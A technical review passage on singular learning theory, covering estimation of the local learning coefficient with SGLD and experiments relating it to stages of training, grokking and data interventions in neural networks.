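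But this reply defends Watanabe's formula only if n is small enough for the difference between the two losses to have little effect, and large enough for the simpler loss to have reached its large-data limit. Some values of n meet both requirements for w⁴ + 0.01w². For the power-law matrix with its smallest 900 values set to zero, the two losses differ by at least 1.15 at some settings, so the guarantee fails even when n = 1. Nobody has shown that any range of n meets both requirements for large networks.

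A different reply keeps the measured quantities but drops the singularities as their explanation. The derivative of the noise-free free energy with respect to log n is exactly n times the average excess loss over the posterior. This effective coefficient measures how quickly the complexity penalty is growing at a given n, whether or not the loss has a singularity, and it tends to λ as n goes to infinity. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, had already treated the number of examples as an inverse temperature and defined a "learning capacity" by analogy with heat capacity.

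Vaintrob favours this reply. He thinks many of the experiments done under the name of singular learning theory are valuable, but that they measure thermodynamic quantities that don't depend on the singular limit. These quantities are mathematically well defined, but only experiments can show whether we can learn anything from them about a network's structure or its ability to generalise.

Outside the large-data limit, a small measured coefficient also need not indicate a singularity. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) points out that real models train for a finite number of steps and often stop far from saturation, so their posteriors would be spread out even without singularities. For example, the loss 10⁻⁶w² is regular, with λ = 1/2. But if w is uniform between −1 and 1 and n = 10,000, its effective coefficient is 0.003, because the data barely constrain w.

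Vaintrob hopes that singularities might still explain learning in terms of a smaller set of variables that summarise the weights. This is a conjecture, and Vaintrob doesn't identify the variables.

### A bound for learners that are not Bayesian

In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, published in November 2026, Atsuyoshi Muta and Masaaki Imaizumi extended the theory in another direction. Their bound on the gap between training loss and population loss doesn't contain the number of weights explicitly and applies to any training algorithm, including SGD. It makes these assumptions:

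- Some setting w₀ predicts as well as any function could.
- The loss is an analytic function of the data and the weights, and the data are bounded.
- At w₀, the variance of the loss gradient between examples is at most a constant times the curvature in every direction. This holds for the log loss, and for the squared loss with bounded outputs.
- Training ends within a small distance δ of w₀.

The third assumption implies that if the population loss has no curvature in some direction, no single example's loss changes in that direction to first order. Near w₀, the loss functions therefore differ mainly along the curved directions. The number of these is the rank of the Hessian, which is at most 2λ. This limits how many distinct loss functions the neighbourhood contains at a given precision, and a standard argument then gives

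L(w) ≤ L_n(w) + 96√(2λAB/n) + Cδ² + η

with probability at least 1 − e^(−nη²/(2B²)), for any positive η. B is the largest loss in the neighbourhood, A limits how fast an example's loss changes along the curved directions, and C depends on second derivatives of the loss.

The bound is very loose at realistic dataset sizes. With λ = 10, A = B = 1 and 50,000 examples, the term containing λ is 1.92, but two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 18 million examples. By comparison, Watanabe's λ/n for the averaged predictions of a Bayesian learner would be 0.0002 at 50,000 examples.

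Much of the conclusion also follows from the assumption about where training ends. Because w₀ is a minimum, every setting within δ of it has a population loss within order δ² of the best possible. A theory of generalisation has to explain, in large part, why training on finite data should end so close to a perfect solution.

The proof also does not show that λ predicts generalisation better than the Hessian does. It first derives the bound using the Hessian's rank and then replaces the rank with 2λ, which can only loosen the bound.

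Muta and Imaizumi also compared estimates of λ with Hessian eigenvalues in small networks. With GELU neurons, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the number of large eigenvalues was at most roughly twice the estimate. With ReLU neurons, which break the analyticity assumption, the results didn't clearly support the theorem.

Vaintrob's objection about exactness also applies to this bound. A direction with very slight curvature adds as much to the rank as a sharply curved one, so a small change to the loss can raise 2λ almost to the number of weights. The bound then loses most of its advantage over classical bounds that count parameters.

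## How the learning coefficient is estimated in a trained network

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient λ exactly for a network of practical size, so experiments such as those on compressing Pythia use an estimate, λ̂. Lau and colleagues introduced a method that starts at a trained solution w*, moves the weights randomly nearby, and records the average rise in loss. Around a degenerate solution, many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the average rise is small.

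### The formula

The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where n is the number of training examples, L_n(w*) is the training loss at the solution, and E[L_n(w)] is the average training loss of the wandering weights. These weights follow a distribution whose density is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term in the exponent favours weights that fit the data, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior, and β = 1 would give the ordinary posterior. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, which they took from Watanabe's WBIC. For a million examples this is 0.072, so the weights can reach losses about 14 times further above the minimum than at β = 1. With β = 1/log n, n times the average excess loss is λ log n, so multiplying it by β gives λ.

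The second term pulls the weights back towards w*. The definition of the local coefficient uses a ball around the solution, but a sampler has trouble with a sharp boundary, so Lau and colleagues replaced the ball with this Gaussian pull of strength γ. They conjecture that the replacement leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable γ.

A quadratic bowl is a useful check. Suppose the loss rises by ½h_i times the square of the change in weight i, so h_i is the curvature in that direction. Each weight then has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ), and its contribution to λ̂ is

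½ × nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

If nβh_i is much larger than γ for every weight, each weight contributes ½ and the total is d/2, the correct value for a regular model. A flat direction correctly contributes nothing.

With a million examples and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.49 to the estimate, but one with curvature 0.00001 contributes only 0.21, although in theory both should contribute ½. The estimate therefore counts a slightly curved direction as partly flat, and the settings determine how slight the curvature has to be for this to happen.

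### Sampling with SGLD

Nobody can compute the average E[L_n(w)] directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples, and record the loss on that batch.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch loss, and move the weights downhill by ε/2 times nβ times the gradient, where ε is the step size.
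4. Move the weights towards w* by ε/2 times γ times their distance from it.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to every weight.
6. Repeat from step 2, usually for thousands of steps.
7. Discard the early steps, before the loss has stopped rising. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

This procedure samples from the tempered posterior because a large cloud of samplers that already has that distribution will keep it. Steps 3 and 4 move samplers towards regions of higher density, and the noise in step 5 spreads them towards regions of lower density. Both flows are proportional to the slope of the density. The factor of ½ in the moves and the noise variance of ε make the flows equal and opposite, so the density of the cloud doesn't change.

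That argument is exact only for infinitely small steps and gradients computed on the full dataset. In a quadratic bowl with curvature h, a finite step size ε makes the variance of a weight too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4), where a = nβh + γ. The variance is 11% too large at εa = 0.4, and the sampler diverges at εa = 4. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size. If εa = 0.4 in that direction, a direction where a is 10,000 times smaller needs about 25,000 steps to spread out.

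There is less theory for degenerate losses. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence proofs for the sampler assume the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails for two or more layers. Earlier work had shown that even the full-gradient version of the sampler diverges in such cases.

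The loss w⁴ suggests why sampling near a solution can work anyway. With a million examples and ε = 10⁻⁶, and ignoring the pull toward the starting point, a downhill step lands farther from the minimum than it began only when w is beyond about 3.7. Typical samples lie around 0.04, so a sampler that starts at the minimum is extremely unlikely to get that far. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard a proper explanation as an open problem.

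### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are the natural test for the estimate λ̂ because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Furman and Lau (2024, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*) and Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes, gave about half of the weight matrices a random rank, and compared λ̂ with the exact values.

| Approximate number of weights | Hidden layers | Widths | Training examples | SGLD steps | Networks |
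|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates were close to the known values at every size, although some runs diverged. They remained accurate when the starting point was a solution found by SGD instead of one constructed to be perfect. This matters because, in practice, λ̂ uses the training data twice, once to find w* and once to measure the loss around it.

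Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient of any perfect solution, but the solution being tested could have a larger one. An estimate that matched the formula could therefore have been too low.

For networks with activation functions, Furman and Lau could only check whether different measurements agree. They used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at each step and corrects for the finite step size. The estimates were nearly identical for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Small batches therefore had little effect on the estimates for this network, but its true λ is unknown.

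They also multiplied one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and divided the next by the same constant, which leaves the function and λ unchanged. λ̂ did not change as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they set each layer's step size by hand to compensate for the rescaling. With exact compensation, the sampler follows the same path as in the original network apart from the pull towards w*, so this result is almost guaranteed.

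Lau and colleagues then applied the method to larger networks with no known coefficient:

- A small language model with 3.4 million weights gave similar values of λ̂ in ten training runs, all a small fraction of the number of weights.
- A ReLU network with 1.9 million weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, gave values of around 1,000. Over 80 runs with each training method, λ̂ was lower on average after training with entropy-SGD, a variant of SGD designed to seek regions of low free energy, than after ordinary SGD.
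- ResNet18, a standard image network, had a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy when they trained it on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum.

The entropy-SGD result is a reasonable test of whether λ̂ moves in the expected direction. None of the three results shows whether the absolute value of λ̂ is right, and Furman and Lau state that its accuracy in nonlinear networks will remain unproven until mathematicians derive exact learning coefficients for those networks.

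### Comparing samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland closed the gap in the deep linear test by constructing solutions whose own local coefficient is known exactly. For networks of 100,000 to 100 million weights, they used the most degenerate perfect solutions, where Aoyagi's formula applies. They also used more typical solutions, but only for networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because computing the coefficient of a typical solution requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which takes too long for larger networks.

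They compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size of each weight, and two that use momentum. The adaptive versions use rules from RMSProp and Adam, two common training algorithms. RMSProp takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. If every weight has the same step size, steps small enough for steep directions are so small that shallow directions need many of them, and adapting the step size reduces this problem.

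Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD, many runs diverged at those step sizes. On the larger networks, the two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. They also ranked pairs of solutions correctly more often, which matters for experiments meant only to find which of two solutions has the larger coefficient.

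Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are easy to spot. When the step is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value, whereas the Adam version's estimates get worse gradually. They saw a similar advantage over plain SGLD in a four-layer language model, where SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses an adaptive sampler of the same kind.

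The adaptive samplers did less well on small networks. Both overestimated λ at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. Either error would exaggerate the difference between a typical solution and a very degenerate one.

Deep linear networks are also an incomplete test. Their coefficients always equal half the number of independent conditions that a perfect solution must satisfy locally, so counting dimensions is enough to find them. This method fails for a loss such as w⁴, so a sampler could pass the whole benchmark and still handle that kind of degeneracy badly.

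### Step size, chain length and the pull

Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. λ̂ is too low if the step size is so small that the weights do not spread out before sampling ends, and too high if the step size is large enough to cause numerical errors. They recommend computing how often a sampler with an exact correction would accept the proposed steps, and choosing a step size that gives an average acceptance rate of 90 to 95%. The recorded loss should also be completely flat before averaging begins, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate.

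Lau and colleagues obtained the MNIST estimate of around 1,000 using 400 steps with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 100. In the quadratic calculation with these settings and β = 1/log n, a direction with curvature 0.01 would contribute only about 0.08 by the last step, instead of 0.5. If the network has many such directions, its true λ could be far above 1,000. The comparison with 1.9 million weights depends on this absolute value, although the comparison between the two training methods does not.

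If γ, the strength of the pull, is too large, it hides the shape of the loss, but if it is too small, the weights can drift to regions with a lower loss than w*, which can make λ̂ negative. Lau and colleagues recommend γ values from 1 to 10 when this happens.

The pull towards w* sometimes has little effect. In the tests on networks with 100 million weights, γ = 1 would eventually let a weight in a flat direction spread to a standard deviation of 1, but 50,000 steps with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ take it only to about 0.03. The length of the run therefore kept the weights close to w*, although it does not appear in the formula for λ̂. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, a central question in explaining why these methods work is what determines the region a sampler explores.

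### Weights that are not at a minimum

Researchers often want to measure λ̂ partway through training, when the weights are still moving downhill. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates what happens on a loss that is a pure slope with gradient g. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull stops it, and the estimate becomes

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

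With nβ = 5,000, γ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.01, the estimate λ̂ is −25. Doubling γ halves λ̂ to −12.5, so the estimate depends on the settings as well as the network.

Cai builds on Imai's 2019 alternative, which multiplies the variance of the loss by (nβ)². This also gives d/2 for a quadratic bowl with a weak pull, and it does not require the loss at w*. But on the pure slope it gives +25 instead of −25, so it does not recover a coefficient there either.

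The variance also includes noise from the choice of batch. Cai measures this noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracts it. In small networks trained on MNIST, the noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at one point in training, enough to hide a later rise that is visible after the correction.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer an explanation of why estimates can be reliable even when a network is not at an exact minimum of the loss. They break the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths and prove, under certain assumptions, that the estimate λ̂ is insensitive to patterns weaker than a certain threshold. A language model that has learned only the strong patterns is then close to a minimum of the loss on a simplified version of the data, and λ̂ describes that loss.

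### Why the estimate changes with temperature

Plain SGLD is often easier to run at values of β other than 1/log n, and Chen and Murfet note that Watanabe's theorem permits any fixed multiple of 1/log n. The choice of multiple matters only at finite n, where they describe β as controlling how much detail of the loss the estimate resolves.

The quadratic formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a loss has 1,000 directions, with curvatures spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰, and γ = 1. At nβ = 1,000, about 300 directions are steep enough to contribute, and λ̂ is about 150. At nβ = 100,000, it is about 250. Every tenfold increase in nβ adds another 50, with no intermediate value more correct than another, until λ̂ approaches the true value of 500 at nβ well above 10¹⁰.

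In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that in real networks λ̂ does not even approximately level off in the way the theory predicts. His later post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* examines a network with 128 tanh neurons and 256 weights whose target is the zero function. He splits the network's output into polynomial components of increasing degree, whose sizes fall off very quickly. With n examples, only components whose squared size is above about 1/n matter. The number of these grows roughly as (log n)², and he conjectures that λ̂ grows in the same way. Consistent with this, the square root of λ̂ in his sampling experiment rose in a nearly straight line against log β.

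This evidence comes from one small network, and Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is finicky and the measurement could be flawed. The post also gave the true coefficient as 64. After a reader and Watanabe both pointed out that this was too high, he agreed in the comments on *Learning zero*. A smaller true value means λ̂ could level off sooner than the post predicts, though he maintains this does not change the basic problem.

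Vaintrob still considers λ̂ a well-grounded measure of degeneracy at a finite scale. In *Memorization generalization in practice*, he proposes measuring it over a range of temperatures. For simple algorithms, he expects the estimate to stay flat between jumps, and to jump at each temperature where noise destroys another part of the learned computation.

### Comparisons at fixed settings

Lau and colleagues recommend comparing values of λ̂ between related networks instead of interpreting each value on its own. In the ResNet18 experiments, they fixed the sampler's settings for each set of runs and varied one feature of training at a time. Errors that affect all the networks equally do not change the order of the estimates. The same reasoning supports tracking λ̂ through a single training run, provided the weights stay close enough to a minimum.

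Using the same settings for every network does not guarantee a fair comparison, because one step size may suit some networks and not others. The ranking of networks by λ̂ can also depend on the temperature. Suppose one solution has 100 directions with curvature 1, another has 200 with curvature 0.0001, and all other directions are flat. With γ = 1, λ̂ is about 50 for the first and 9 for the second at nβ = 1,000. At nβ = 1,000,000 it is still about 50 for the first but 99 for the second. The true coefficients are 50 and 100, so only the higher nβ ranks the solutions correctly, but the lower one may be closer to the amount of data the network actually had. A claim that one network is more degenerate than another is therefore much stronger if it holds over a range of temperatures, step sizes and values of γ.

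## What the coefficient does during training

Much of the evidence connecting λ to SGD comes from measuring λ̂ repeatedly during training and comparing it with what the network has learned. The first detailed study used a network small enough that λ could be calculated exactly for some of its solutions.

### The toy model of superposition

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a toy model of superposition, which is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues analysed a version with six inputs, two hidden units and six outputs in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Each example has one non-zero input, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network has to reproduce all six inputs. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b holds six biases, for 18 weights in total.

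Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that shows how the network stores one input. If two arrows point in similar directions, one input interferes with the other's output, so good solutions spread the arrows out. Chen and colleagues found critical points of the loss (points where the gradient is zero) at which the tips of some arrows form a regular polygon.

| Solution | Treatment of the sixth input | λ | Loss |
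|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | ignored | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | always guesses its average, 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | stored like the others | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Counting dimensions gives these values of λ. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss. At the 6-gon, the loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions, so λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow (two weights) and its bias can also vary without affecting the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias negative. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7.

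The trade-off in the free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner should favour the 5-gon with few examples and the 6-gon with many. The λ and loss terms alone put the switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also accounted for the prior, which gives the 6-gon's longer arrows a lower density, and this raised the prediction to 601. They then sampled from the posterior using ten datasets of each size and found that the 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

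This is good agreement for a formula that is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, but it depends on a factor of two in the loss. The paper's probability model implies a loss of half the squared error, while the table lists the full squared error. Halving the table's losses would move the predicted switch to about 1,300 examples, so the sampler presumably used the full squared error.

### Transitions in SGD

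Bayesian transitions happen as the number of examples grows, whereas any transitions in SGD happen over training time, usually on a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues trained the same network on 1,000 examples, starting close to a solution with four arrows to make transitions easier to see. A minority of the 30 runs had transitions, and in those runs the loss stayed on plateaus and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus matched critical points the team had already classified, and λ̂ rose at every drop.

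SGD went from four arrows to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon, but Chen and colleagues never saw it go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which was the clearest transition in the Bayesian experiment. Their approximation to the free energy puts the posterior odds at 1,000 examples at about 50,000 to one in favour of the 6-gon over the 5⁺-gon. SGD therefore reached a solution with very low posterior probability given the same data. They suggest that a Bayesian transition may have no SGD counterpart if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

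They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some dataset size. Their free energy curves support this for all the transitions they observed except two, where the result was unclear.

This test is easy to pass. If we ignore the constant terms, any move that lowers the loss and raises λ has a Bayesian counterpart, because the two free energies must cross at some number of examples. Checking the hypothesis therefore mostly means checking that λ̂ rises when the loss falls. The estimates were also imperfect, since λ̂ was negative at the most degenerate solutions and λ cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues argue that λ̂ still ranked the solutions correctly.

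### Why the estimate rises as the loss falls

Once there is enough data, a solution with a lower loss has a lower free energy even if its λ is larger. A rising λ̂ is therefore consistent with the idea that training favours solutions with a small λ.

More directly, λ also rises because the network starts to use more of its weights. Changing a weight the network doesn't use has no effect on the loss, but once the network's answers depend on that weight, changing it usually makes them worse. Storing the sixth input in the toy model constrains three weights that were previously free, and λ rises by 3/2.

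The rise is therefore compatible with a preference for small λ, but only weak evidence for one. We would expect λ̂ to rise under any training method that lowers the loss by using more weights. A fall in λ̂ while the loss stays constant would be more informative.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports both patterns. Its network controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a walled grid, and the cheese is in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. Training usually passes through three phases:

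- The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. λ̂ averages 28.
- The mouse heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way. λ̂ averages 126.
- The mouse goes straight to the cheese. λ̂ averages 329.

These averages come from 25 training runs with the same settings. At each transition, λ̂ rose quickly as the regret (the gap between the expected reward and the best possible) quickly fell. If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have kept seeking the corner instead of the cheese. The paper uses this to illustrate how a simpler but unintended goal can prevail for part of training. With some other settings, the network skipped this phase.

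During the last phase, λ̂ fell gradually in every run, although the mouse's behaviour and the regret hardly changed. We would expect this if SGD drifts towards more degenerate versions of the same solution. We can't tell from this whether a smaller λ improves performance, because the mouse was already behaving almost optimally. The paper leaves open how its Bayesian theory relates to SGD.

### Stages in small transformers

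Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar stages in two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and solved regression problems, in which it had to predict y for a new x after seeing several pairs (x, y) that follow an unknown linear rule.

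They tracked λ̂ through training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then measured how the networks' behaviour and internal structure changed between boundaries.

| Model | Training steps | λ̂ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | rises | predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | rises | starts to use positions and learns common short sequences |
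| Language | 6,500–8,500 | falls | some attention heads start to focus on the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | rises | induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | rises | predicts zero, the best guess that ignores the example pairs |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | rises | learns to infer the rule from the pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | falls | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
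| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | falls | gets worse still on unusually large inputs |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This lets a model complete an unusual name that has already appeared once in the text. Each network also had a fifth stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

Five training runs of each network gave similar stages, at least until late in training. In the regression network, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one of the four boundaries between stages, so λ̂ contained information that they did not. However, Hoogland and colleagues chose which changes to measure after using λ̂ to divide the training run into stages. With many possible measurements and long stages, finding some change in most stages is less surprising than correctly predicting a particular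 change in advance.

The falls in λ̂ are harder to explain than the rises. In the regression network, many weights in the normalisation layers (which rescale the signals passing through the network) went to zero. Other weights then stopped affecting the output, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall. Lowering λ at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but they say a full theoretical account of these stages is an open problem. Despite the word "drives" in the title, they leave it to future work to establish a causal connection between degeneracy and development.

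### Grokking as a move between basins

Grokking comes closer to a test at equal loss, because the network fits its training data long before it predicts new examples well. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a basin (a region of low training loss) where the network memorises the data to a basin with a smaller λ where it generalises.

Researchers trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo a prime p. Each network had K hidden neurons that square their inputs. In the main experiment, p was 53, K was 1,024, and the network trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Averaged over 100 runs, training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the other pairs climbed, even though λ̂ was calculated from only the training data.

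Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. They report that the λ̂ curves also correlate with how severe the grokking is under different settings. They kept the sampler's settings fixed throughout and did not interpret the absolute values of λ̂.

Their exact formulas support the theory less than the measured curves do. For the memorising solution, λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or between about 2,783 and 27,136 in the main experiment. For a typical generalising solution, λ is K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896 in the same experiment. This is larger than both bounds, but their account requires the generalising solution to have the smaller λ.

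The formula for the generalising solution gives a smaller value if the network effectively uses fewer distinct neurons. That value falls below the upper bound for memorising only if there are at most 343 distinct neurons, and below the lower bound only if there are at most 35. The two formulas also describe different models, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second layer's weights. A complete calculation for the memorising solution could give a larger λ. The argument that the network moves to a smaller λ therefore depends on the measurements.

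Those measurements show that λ̂ falls during grokking, but they don't explain why. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, peaked and fell at about the same time. The two diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when λ̂ kept falling and the trace began to rise. During the transition, λ̂ therefore gave little information that curvature did not. A general reduction in curvature could even have caused part of the fall in λ̂, because the sampler treats slightly curved directions as partly flat.

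### Waiting times and task difficulty

If grokking is a move between basins, the time between memorising and grokking may depend exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada (2025) tested this hypothesis in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. It is based on an analogy with Arrhenius's law in chemistry, under which reactions slow down exponentially as the energy barrier gets higher.

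Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and analysed the 168 that grokked. The logarithm of the waiting time tended to fall as the free energy difference increased, but a straight line explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada considers this downward slope consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula as written predicts an upward slope unless the effective temperature is negative. A second test, on 60 superposition models, gave an upward slope, but a cruder method of detecting transitions gave a downward one. Lakkapragada judged that test inconclusive.

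Even a perfect measurement of the free energy difference might not have worked, because the rate in Arrhenius's law depends on the barrier between two states, not on the difference in their free energy. Paper, for example, releases a lot of energy when it burns, but it doesn't catch fire by itself at room temperature. Lakkapragada proposes measuring the barrier in future work.

The same paper also tested how λ̂ grows as a task gets harder:

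- **Polynomials** of degree 1 to 1,000, fitted to 500 points. The model is regular, so λ should be about half the number of coefficients, but λ̂ was lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval.
- **Linear networks** with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. In theory λ is r(200 − r)/2. The fitted curve had the right shape, but its coefficients were about 13% too small.
- **Autoencoders**, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, given data that vary in r dimensions. λ̂ grew almost exactly linearly with r, a result for which Lakkapragada had no theoretical prediction.

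Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, so a narrow interval can't make the polynomial model singular, as Lakkapragada suggests it does. A more likely explanation is that the loss curves too little in some directions for the sampler to detect the curvature. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature for the coefficient of x²⁰ is proportional to the average of x⁴⁰, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A polynomial of degree 500 or more also has more coefficients than data points, so its training loss is exactly flat in some directions.

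In all three experiments, the model grew with the difficulty of the task. In the autoencoder experiment, for example, each extra dimension added 256 connections, so the linear growth of λ̂ could simply reflect the number of weights. Separating the effects of size and difficulty would require training the same network on tasks of different difficulty.

### Changing the data to change the solution

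These experiments only measure λ̂ as a network learns, so none of them can show that λ influences what it learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) intervened by changing the training data.

Their method starts by estimating susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how much some posterior average, such as the average excess loss near a solution, would change if one training example counted slightly more. They estimate it from the covariance between that example's loss and the quantity of interest as the weights vary around the solution. Collecting these numbers in a matrix χ gives an approximate rule,

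change in the measured quantities = χ × change in the weighting of the examples.

Inverting the rule gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They used the susceptibilities to pick out tokens that complete a repeated sequence, then multiplied the influence of those tokens on training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four networks at each setting. At 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4 they formed earlier than in ordinary training, and networks trained at 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. This shows that the method can identify data that matter to a circuit, but it doesn't test the role of λ. The result at 0 is also unsurprising, because training at that setting didn't reward the network for predicting repeated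 sequences.

The second experiment targeted λ directly. Transformers were trained to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "))((", so two rules fit the data perfectly. The nested rule checks the order of the brackets, while the equal-count rule only compares their numbers. Only the nested rule rejects the omitted strings, so testing a network on them shows which rule it has learned.

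If both rules have equal loss, a Bayesian learner should favour the one with the smaller λ. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise λ for one rule but not the other, and generated more examples like them. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have an extra pair of opening or closing brackets and mostly close brackets before opening them. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset.

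| Training data | λ̂ for the equal-count rule | λ̂ for the nested rule | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | hardly changes | rises | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | falls | falls much more | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule, as predicted. The almost-equal strings pushed networks towards the nested rule, as intended. Wang and Murfet had chosen these strings to raise λ for the equal-count rule, but λ̂ fell for both rules. The shift matches the theory only because λ̂ fell further for the nested rule. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for the linear approximation to hold.

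This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because calculations based on λ guided a change in the data that altered which solution the networks learned. But the new examples also changed the gradient at every step of training. Training on strings that are almost nested but have the wrong number of brackets directly rewards counting, so one could have predicted the shift towards the equal-count rule without using λ. A stricter experiment would compare added examples that encourage counting to the same degree but have different effects on λ.

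### Test error at equal training loss

None of the studies covered here shows that, among networks with the same architecture and equal training loss, those with a lower λ̂ have a lower test error. The grokking runs come closest, but they compare the same network at different times in training, and much else about it changes between those times. In the image networks that Lau and colleagues measured, a lower λ̂ was associated with higher test accuracy, but the training settings that lowered λ̂ could have raised accuracy in other ways.

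The bracket experiment compares solutions with equal loss, but its test strings come from outside the training distribution. The designer's intent determines which rule is more accurate on those strings, and λ doesn't measure that intent.

A lower λ̂ does not always accompany better generalisation. Cullen and colleagues' networks eventually generalised at every width they tried, yet the final λ̂ grew in proportion to the width. Lakkapragada mentions an experiment on sine waves in which a wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower λ̂ than a simpler model that generalised. These comparisons involve different architectures, so they don't rule out a relationship within one architecture. The regression transformer gives a more direct reason for caution, because it became less reliable on large inputs while its λ̂ was falling.

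A better test would train many copies of one network that differ only in their random seeds, stop each at the same training loss, and check whether λ̂, estimated at several sampling temperatures, predicts their test errors. Lakkapragada's modular addition networks might have provided a version of this test, since 332 of the 500 never grokked, but the study computed λ̂ only for the 168 that did.

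## Experiments that sample weights at random

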